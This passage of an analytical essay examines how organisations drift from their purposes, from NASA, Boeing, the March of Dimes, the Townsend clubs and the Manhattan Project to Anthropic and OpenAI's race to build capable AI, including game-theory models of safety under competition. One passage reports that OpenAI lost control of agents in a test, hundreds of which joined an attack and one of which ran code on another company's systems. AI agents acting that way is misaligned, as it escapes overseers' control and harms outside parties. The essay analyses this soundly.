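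Boeing's conduct is harder than NASA's to explain as the normalisation of deviance, because employees discussed in writing how to avoid extra pilot training and the company admitted deceiving its regulator. Yet probably no one at Boeing thought the MAX would crash. Different people changed MCAS, assessed its failures and dealt with training, and each had only some of the relevant information, much like the managers behind the Zeebrugge ferry. The most troubling decisions came after the Lion Air crash, when Boeing and the FAA could no longer treat the danger as theoretical but still judged that the aircraft could fly while they waited for a fix.

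### Hindsight and the missing cases

Investigators read old memos already knowing that an accident followed. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, knowing the outcome of an event made people think it had been more predictable, and they were mostly unaware of this influence. By 2003 NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. Most of those parts never caused an accident, but a waiver for one that did looks damning in hindsight.

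One way to guard against hindsight is to rely on warnings people gave before the outcome. Thiokol's engineers recommended against the launch the evening before, and the FAA's analysts made their estimate three months before the Ethiopian crash. But investigators would also have to count the warnings that no accident followed, and they rarely do.

NASA's managers made an instructive mistake of this kind on the eve of the Challenger launch. They looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at everything from 53°F to 75°F. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, only three had damaged rings, while all four flights at 63°F or below did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was only about 1 in 300.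 (This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.)

People who study only disasters make the same mistake as those managers. Suppose that 90 of 100 hazardous organisations are under strong schedule pressure, and that one in ten has a disaster, with or without pressure. Nine of the ten disasters would then involve schedule pressure, even though pressure caused none of them. Rasmussen supported his model with Bhopal, Chernobyl and other well-known accidents, so his evidence has the same weakness. Case studies can show how a particular warning got lost, but not how often pressure leads to an accident.

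Testing whether financial pressure erodes safety requires data on organisations that avoided failure as well as those that failed. In 1990, the economist Nancy Rose published a study of large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents later, especially among the smaller carriers. This supports the idea, though less profitable airlines may also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their management.

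### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at American air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear power station, and two aircraft carriers.

The carriers landed planes every minute or so on a crowded, moving deck, with crews averaging about 20 years old. Officers gave the orders in routine work, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a very junior sailor could stop a landing. The crews also rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. In a story that researchers often repeat, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent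 its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the officers publicly commended him.

At NASA in 2003, by contrast, the engineers who wanted images had to justify them to a manager who was worried about the next launch. The carrier's crew could stop first and find out later whether they had needed to. So Rasmussen's drift towards the limit of safety doesn't seem inevitable, or at least people can hold it back for a long time.

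This research also has a selection problem, because the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested its conclusions in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on American nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident, and found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty circuit set off the wrong alarm, and pilots who thought war had begun prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them. Sagan also found that the military had often played down such incidents and learned little from them, so a clean record can partly reflect luck and poor reporting. He leaned towards Charles Perrow's view in *Normal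 Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and tightly linked that occasional disasters are unavoidable.

The high-reliability organisations also faced a different kind of pressure. La Porte stressed that they had generous resources and a public that would not tolerate failure. Air traffic controllers work under great strain, but they can keep planes on the ground when there are too many, and passengers put up with the delay. A navy in peacetime doesn't lose customers when a carrier stops flying to look for a tool. Boeing, by contrast, was losing orders to a rival, and NASA had to defend its budget. A better test would be to follow reliable organisations as competition grows or budgets shrink, and measure whether people still feel free to stop the work.

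## When is a change of purpose reasonable rather than a failure?

Some changes of purpose are sensible. If a charity defeats the disease it was fighting, its staff have to close it or find something else for it to do. The American sociologist Peter Blau, who studied two government agencies in the 1950s, called adopting a new goal in such cases "the succession of goals". He thought an organisation has to find new goals as it achieves its old ones, partly "to justify its existence" (quoted in Banton and Sills, *Voluntary Associations*). Goal succession is therefore hard to tell from goal displacement, because a wish to keep the organisation going can motivate both.

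### From polio to birth defects

President Franklin Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided because of polio, created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. The Foundation paid for research and patient care with small donations from millions of people, collected in a yearly campaign called the March of Dimes. By 1954 it was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS, although heart disease, cancer and tuberculosis were greater threats.

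*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the Foundation's archives to show how its leaders prepared for success. When Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine with the Foundation's money in 1951, O'Connor compared himself to a head of General Motors whose car was about to become obsolete. He asked Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public, and Columbia University researchers interviewed another 1,000, as well as 234 leaders of local chapters. Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new programme and shortlisted old age, mental health, arthritis and birth defects.

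Glasser considered old age a huge public health problem, but the leaders rejected it, partly because they expected it to bore the chapters. One of his criteria was that the new problem should threaten people of every class and region, so that the Foundation could keep raising money through small gifts. The leaders were choosing an end partly to suit the means they already had. That is reasonable up to a point, since a charity that is good at virus research and collecting dimes should probably look for a problem where those skills help. But old people's needs then counted for less because they didn't suit the fundraising.

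Salk's vaccine proved effective in April 1955. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the Foundation would continue its work on polio and add arthritis, birth defects and other diseases. By then donations had been falling for several years. In 1959 the chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for this care, and in a January 1960 column Eleanor Roosevelt told her readers that he would (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960). O'Connor ended the payments that year. He also told the chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a research fund at headquarters.

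The Foundation handed its arthritis work over to a reorganised rival in 1964 and concentrated on birth defects. Donations rose in 1965 for the first time in a decade, but did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation.

David Sills predicted in *The Volunteers* (1957) that the Foundation would adapt, because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose association. He was right that it would survive, but survival doesn't show that the change was justified. Banton and Sills include a table that classes four other associations as successful or unsuccessful, largely by what happened to their membership, influence and fundraising. An organisation could do well on all three after abandoning its purpose.

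### The Townsend clubs

In 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, proposed that the federal government use a 2% tax on transactions to pay $200 a month to retired Americans over 60, who would have to spend it within the month. He expected this to relieve poverty among old people and help end the Depression. At its peak his movement had 8,000 clubs and two million members, according to UC Irvine's *The Townsend Plan* (2024), and by the late 1930s more than 100 members of Congress belonged to a Townsend caucus. Congress never adopted the plan, but it passed the Social Security Act in 1935. History News Network's *Creating the “Senior Citizen” Political Identity* calls the movement arguably the main force behind that law's old-age pensions.

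The movement then lost support. During the Second World War, Time reported that up to 40% of club members in Long Beach and San Diego had gone back to work. The Social Security Administration's *Excerpts From Francis Townsend's Autobiography* explains that Congress expanded Social Security in 1950, after which the program paid out more than welfare for old people did.

In a 1955 paper, the sociologist Messinger examined what became of the organisation. In Banton and Sills's summary, it took on the new aims of providing recreation for old people and keeping itself going through retail sales. It could no longer recruit effectively, and its membership fell sharply.

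Neither activity was new. In the 1930s, the organisers had used card parties, quilting bees and raffles to bring people to meetings, and had sold badges and tyre covers to raise money, according to the encyclopedia entry *Townsend Plan*. A card party first held to draw people to a speech about pensions could gradually become their main reason for coming, without anyone deciding that it should.

The clubs had not won, so they were not entitled to relax. The problem Townsend wanted to solve remained after most people had lost interest in his solution. By the official measure, more than a third of Americans aged 65 or over were still poor in 1959.

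### The bomb after Germany gave up

Early in the Second World War, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began to study whether an atomic bomb was possible. He reasoned that the Allies could stop Germany from using such a bomb only by having one themselves. Miller (2005) quotes him as saying that he never imagined the Allies using theirs, even against Germany. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb.

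*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Project. Groves remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked, but he explained in an interview published by the National Security Archive that he stayed because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, and he asked to leave.

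Security officers then produced a file accusing Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. Their chief conceded that it was worthless, but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. CERN Courier describes the circumstances as "far more complicated" than his essay suggests, so the essay is better evidence of how he remembered his reasons than of everything that led him to leave.

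In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Rotblat writes that those who stayed most often told him they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

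Open dissent came mainly from the Project's laboratory in Chicago. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the laboratory had finished its main job, so its scientists had more time for second thoughts. On 1 June 1945, a few weeks after Germany surrendered, the government's Interim Committee on atomic policy concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) replied in *The Franck Report* that fear of a German bomb had been the "compelling reason" for building one so fast.

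The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with representatives of the United Nations watching. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb if those nations and the American public approved. The report argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. If no agreement was possible, it recommended delaying the race by keeping the bomb secret. It also rejected the argument that taxpayers would want a return on their money, since Americans had paid for stocks of poison gas and did not want to use them.

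A panel of four leading scientists advised the Interim Committee against this. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, which appears under the name of panel member Compton, says that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war and that the panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

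On another reading, nobody changed the Project's purpose, because its leaders had always wanted more than protection against Germany. Several documents support this:

- In May 1943 the committee that oversaw the Project discussed where to use the first bomb, and most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific.
- In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that they might use the bomb against Japan, "after mature consideration".
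- In 1954 Groves testified that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942 he had regarded Russia as the enemy, and that he had run the Project on that basis.

Groves's testimony is the weakest of these sources, because he gave it during the Cold War, when he had reason to appear far-sighted about the Soviets. The 1943 committee also still had Germany in mind, and preferred a Japanese target partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode than the Japanese would. But the first two documents show that the leaders were considering an attack on Japan well before Rotblat left. Many of the scientists had joined for a narrower reason than the one their leaders were acting on.

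### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any change of purpose:

1. Did the people entitled to change the goal do so openly? If they did, donors and staff who came for the old goal can object or leave.
2. Does the new goal serve the reason for the old one? Most goals are themselves means to something else, so people can give up a goal and remain faithful to the reason they adopted it.
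3. Does the old goal still win some costly conflicts? This follows from the definition of means taking over ends, which requires the people in charge to decide repeatedly for the means.
4. Do the people who decide gain personally from the change? If they do, they are judging their own case.

| Test | March of Dimes | Townsend clubs | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open change | Yes, in 1958 | No, the pension plan remained the official goal | No, the decisions were secret |
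| Same underlying reason | Yes, protecting children from crippling disease | Barely, since company is not income | Depends on whose reason |
| Old goal still wins | Sometimes | Little sign of it | Does not apply once Germany had given up |
| Personal gain | Yes, the leaders kept their organisation | Probably, since sales supported the organisation | Possibly, since officials had to justify the cost |

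The March of Dimes does well on the first two tests and badly on the fourth. But almost any leaders who keep an organisation open will fail the fourth test, because the alternative is to lose their positions. Failing it is therefore a reason to check the other answers more carefully, and proves little by itself. In this case there is some evidence that the leaders cared about more than size, because they gave up arthritis when another charity was able to take it on. (Arthritis had not moved the public much either, so this may have been an easy sacrifice.)

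The third test produces a more serious criticism. The Foundation cleared its hospital debts and paid for better polio vaccines, but people already disabled by polio lost help with their medical bills. The chapters' insolvency explains much of this, but not all, because in the same year O'Connor moved money into research and committed the Foundation to supporting the new Salk Institute. Someone could approve of the move to birth defects and still think these patients should have come first.

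An institution can easily pass the second test by describing its old reason vaguely. In 1958 O'Connor called the Foundation a "flexible force" that could meet new health problems as they arose, and almost any medical programme would fit that description. The test works better if the reason comes from what founders and donors said when they adopted the old goal. The donors' reason, protecting children from paralysis, extends fairly well to work on birth defects but much less well to work on alcoholism, which was also on Glasser's longer list.

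The Townsend clubs do poorly on all four tests, but it is hard to be angry about their change of purpose. People who went to the card parties knew what they were attending, and lonely people probably enjoyed them. The change would be more troubling if members kept paying because they thought their money was helping to win pensions, when most of it went on running the organisation. The accounts could settle that by showing how much was spent on campaigning. Townsend was still advocating his plan in the 1940s, so a founder's sincerity is poor evidence of what his organisation is doing.

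For the Manhattan Project, the answers depend on whose purpose counts. If the purpose was to deter a German bomb, bombing Japan did not serve it, and the Project continued after the reason for it had gone. If the purpose was to win the war, the reason lasted until Japan surrendered. The first test doesn't settle the matter, because a government at war can hardly announce its plans for a secret weapon. But the government had less excuse for forbidding Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving with colleagues who already knew the secret, since that made it harder for them to reconsider their position.

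The officials may also have been keener to show results because they feared an investigation. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war effort at home, warned Roosevelt that the Project's cost was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring a relentless investigation. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because their wish to end the war quickly would have led to the same decision.

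### Do organisations have goals at all?

All four tests assume that an organisation has a goal to change. Richard Cyert and James March disputed this in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), arguing that only individuals have goals. Like Pfeffer and Salancik after them, they saw a firm as a coalition, but they stressed that the bargain between its members need not be consistent. Sales staff may want large stocks to fill every order, while the finance department wants small ones to save money, and managers may satisfy each in turn without settling which matters more. On this view, someone who says that an organisation has lost its purpose may only mean that a different part of the coalition is now getting its way.

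The objection is right that a charity doesn't want things in the way its director does, but the tests don't require it to. They concern what people publicly committed themselves to, what others gave in return, and what those in charge then decided. If a woman gave ten cents a year to fight polio because O'Connor's campaign asked her to, he owed her an explanation when he wanted the money for something else, whichever theory of organisations is right.

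Stated purposes also affect what people do. The March of Dimes kept O'Connor, its chapters and its fundraising campaign after 1958, but many volunteers left, and donations did not recover until it had a mission that the public could understand. Cyert and March can explain this by counting donors as members of the coalition, but that explanation has to include the purpose the donors thought they were paying for. Cyert and March also accepted that bargaining leaves a firm with working goals, such as those for sales, inventory and profit, and observers can check whether its managers act on them.

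The objection is more useful as a warning against assuming everyone in an organisation shares one purpose. In 1944 Rotblat wanted to deter Hitler, some of his colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and Groves, if Rotblat remembered correctly, was thinking about the Soviet Union. Until Germany gave up on building its own bomb, they could all work on the same one without settling these differences.

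## Why do companies founded to make AI safe compete to build the most capable AI?

Joseph Rotblat began work on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. The founders of two leading AI companies reasoned similarly. OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. The two companies now compete to build the most capable AI.

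Anthropic has explained its reasoning at some length. It depends on four premises:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. Researchers can't learn to make such AI safe without working on the most capable models.
3. A company at the front has more influence over its rivals and over governments.
4. Staying at the front costs so much that the company needs customers and investors.

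If all four are true, capability and revenue are means to safety, and a careful company that gave them up would make the world less safe.

### Testing the premises

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) predicted rapid progress mainly because developers kept putting more computing power into their largest models. The company might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but thought it had to prepare for the rapid one it expected. In a later passage, quoted by kouteiheika on Hacker News, Anthropic called its position a calculated bet and said it wanted safety-focused developers at the frontier "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

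Nobody can test directly whether powerful AI would have arrived without OpenAI or Anthropic, but one can estimate how much later it would have arrived by measuring how long rivals take to match a company's best model. If they need only a few weeks, the company's withdrawal would delay powerful AI very little, but if they need a year, it might cause a year's delay, which could matter a great deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expects other companies to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, the premise that powerful AI was coming anyway is weakest for those two companies, although each can still argue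 that the other would build it.

The premise about safety research is easier to check. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that if large models turn out to be dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. A sceptic could count how many of the main safety findings since then required a frontier model. Amodei compared slowing down to study the risks of 2023's models to doing human psychology on bacteria, though he finds current models extremely informative. The premise was therefore probably weaker when Anthropic first relied on it than it is now.

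Not every group that studies frontier models has to build one, because outsiders can study a company's models if it gives them access. Anthropic replies that a safety-minded organisation also needs to know how to put new findings into real systems quickly, which outsiders can't easily learn.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from hiring as evidence of Anthropic's influence. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". One could test this by listing the practices Anthropic adopted first and checking whether rivals copied them and kept them once they became expensive. Amodei concedes that a company can start such a race without leading,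 though less powerfully, so his argument supports staying near the front more than being first.

The premise about money is the least controversial. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, and reports that the company had raised $141 billion and committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. No charity could raise that much from donors. But relying on so much outside money also creates the kind of dependence that Pfeffer and Salancik described.

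Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to control AI, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Companies have legal reasons to list every threat to their business in such filings, so this one may overstate the danger of falling behind. Even so, the revenue that is supposed to pay for safety now seems to depend on a process that the chief executive considers one of the main risks.

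### What the critics say

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay never discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and Anthropic didn't explain why they would resist or how its work would affect other companies.

Each new competitor gives the others one more rival to stay ahead of. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic took precautions early on. It generally didn't publish research that made models more capable, and it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company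 would not push the frontier, and then released models that did. It is hard to establish what impression people took from private conversations, but the company's behaviour has clearly changed, since by September 2026 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the race.

Critics also object that the argument can justify almost any commercial decision. A new product brings in revenue to buy chips, which make the next model more capable and so give the company more influence over safety. The same reasoning would justify an early release, a lucrative contract or a weaker rule. This flexibility makes the argument as hard to refute as Michels's law of oligarchy.

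Anthropic can answer this only by pointing to decisions that put its mission ahead of its revenue or its lead. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. A list of the real conflicts between its mission and its commercial interests could show how often it does.

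The most serious objection to the argument is that it doesn't tell a company when to stop. Anthropic has partly answered this. It wrote in 2023 that if safety proves unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, and that it would then try to sound the alarm. Amodei repeated in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that he sees no explanation of how the company would find this out.

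Anthropic's own essay strengthens that reply by warning that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot. A company that waits for clear evidence could therefore wait too long. Fixed thresholds would help, because the company would have to choose them before it had a profitable model to defend. Anthropic announced in 2023 that it planned to adopt such thresholds, but it has since dropped its pledge to pause.

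### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

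A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues call *e* enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, *µ*, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

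- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*.
- Disaster becomes more likely by *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. With *n* teams, this happens at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety (*s* = 1) if *µ*/(*en*) exceeds 1. If *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

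Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
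| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. Less obviously, so does knowing more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

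Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge if both *µ* and *e* are low.

TheWrap reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic really knows what the other is doing, criticised "the race dynamic in the fog of war", and asked for more transparency. In the model, though, learning how capable a rival is usually increases the danger. Learning how careful a rival is could reduce it, since a company that wrongly thinks its rival is skimping on precautions may start to do the same. Inspectors who report on a company's precautions but keep its technical progress confidential would probably do more good than full openness.

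### A simpler game

A smaller game shows more directly why two companies might both hurry even though both would prefer not to. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Two firms each choose care or haste. If they make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. Otherwise, the hasty firm wins. A hasty winner causes a disaster with probability 0.2, and a careful winner never does. As before, a firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

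With *e* = 0.6, a rival's safe win is worth 0.4. If both firms are careful, each can expect (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. If one switches to haste, it is certain to win but has only a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster, so it expects 0.8. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| A firm's choice and its rival's | *e* = 0.6 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Care against care | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Haste against care | 0.80 | 0.80 |
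| Care against haste | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Haste against haste | 0.56 | 0.72 |

When *e* is 0.6, each firm does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and get 0.56 each, though they would get 0.7 each, with no risk of disaster, if both were careful. If only one firm is careful, it gets 0.32 and doesn't make anyone safer, because its hasty rival wins anyway. This is the simplest form of the companies' argument against slowing down alone.

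When *e* is 0.2, a firm does best to be careful if its rival is careful, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. But it still does best to be hasty if its rival is hasty, so the outcome depends on trust. A firm does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than about a 44% chance that its rival will be careful too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar situation in a model of two states and calls it "Trust". Both states would rather pause together than race each other, but each fears pausing alone.

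The perceived danger matters as much as the enmity. If haste caused disaster with probability 0.35 instead of 0.2, switching from care to haste would yield only 0.65, and mutual care could hold even at *e* = 0.6. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that states have more reason to pause as the cost of losing control rises. Companies should therefore find it easier to agree on restraint if their leaders believe the danger is great.

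Among other things, the game leaves out customers, who may pay for safety or leave a company that neglects it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), buyers may discover that a developer ignored precautions and refuse its product. If there were a 20% chance of this in the game above, and it left the firm with nothing, a hasty firm facing a careful one would expect a payoff of 0.64 instead of 0.8, and mutual care could hold at *e* = 0.6. Real buyers can judge an unreliable product more easily than a small chance of catastrophe, so they probably put more pressure on companies to provide everyday safety than to prevent the dangers that most worried Anthropic's founders.

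The firms in the game also start level and choose only once. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that falling behind made participants choose less safely. This result needs repeating because it came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race in which players put only themselves at risk. If it holds, a company could act safely while it leads and take more risks once it falls behind.

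### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow how fast it made models more capable. He warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks worse. He said the industry should act now because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July OpenAI had lost control of a group of AI agents during a test. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in an attack, and that one ran code on another company's systems.

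Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, almost as if they were employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs rival developer xAI, also supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. In November Amodei outlined a law that would include audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

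The promise to admit evaluators is some evidence that Anthropic can influence its rivals. But Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so it might have taken a similar step without Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

In the simple game, evaluators could solve the problem at *e* = 0.2, where each firm mainly needs to know that the other is being careful. They would not be enough at *e* = 0.6, because a firm certain of its rival's care would still get 0.8 from haste and only 0.7 from care. An agreement would therefore need a penalty for haste worth more than 0.1.

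On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalty for breaking it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

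These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that companies would spend half their computing on capability research. His result on restraint by one company is more useful here. In his model, if one company slows to the agreed pace, its rivals slow too, but only partway. Unlike in the simple game, slowing alone would achieve something, though much less than a common rule would.

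That makes Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone defensible but not obviously right. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as saying that it will admit evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the whole industry does. The companies can't simply agree to this among themselves, because American competition law may treat such a deal as a conspiracy to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

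Governments may not be willing to help. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while Chinese leaders called the proposal a Cold War tactic. In the game's terms, both described a race with high enmity. Verifying a slowdown would also be hard. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

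Some critics think the proposal serves Anthropic's interests. Karpf notes that it came from a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would burden new companies much more than established ones. Both points are fair, but a rule can help the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer.

*Il Foglio* separates the parts of the plan by which companies they burden. Admitting evaluators requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality, so it is credible evidence of sincerity. Common speed limits would also restrict competitors, and could even protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's support for them would be more convincing if it backed a limit that restricted the leading company most, such as a cap that applied only to models more capable than any rival's.

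## How did OpenAI's purpose fare as it became a business?

OpenAI has a longer public record than Anthropic of choosing between its purpose and its commercial needs. It began as a charity without investors, and by the spring of 2026 it was worth about $852 billion. Its leaders gave reasons each time they changed its structure, so we can compare those reasons with what happened next.

### From donations to investors

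In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit research company that would try to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders wanted an institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired it. Donors pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years.

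The non-profit's board still controlled OpenAI in 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter. The Charter defined the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

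The promise required no sacrifice in 2018, because nobody was close to AGI. But OpenAI did make one small sacrifice in February 2019, when it held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text, because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages until November. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear of misuse misplaced, but says the company learned from it to release models gradually.

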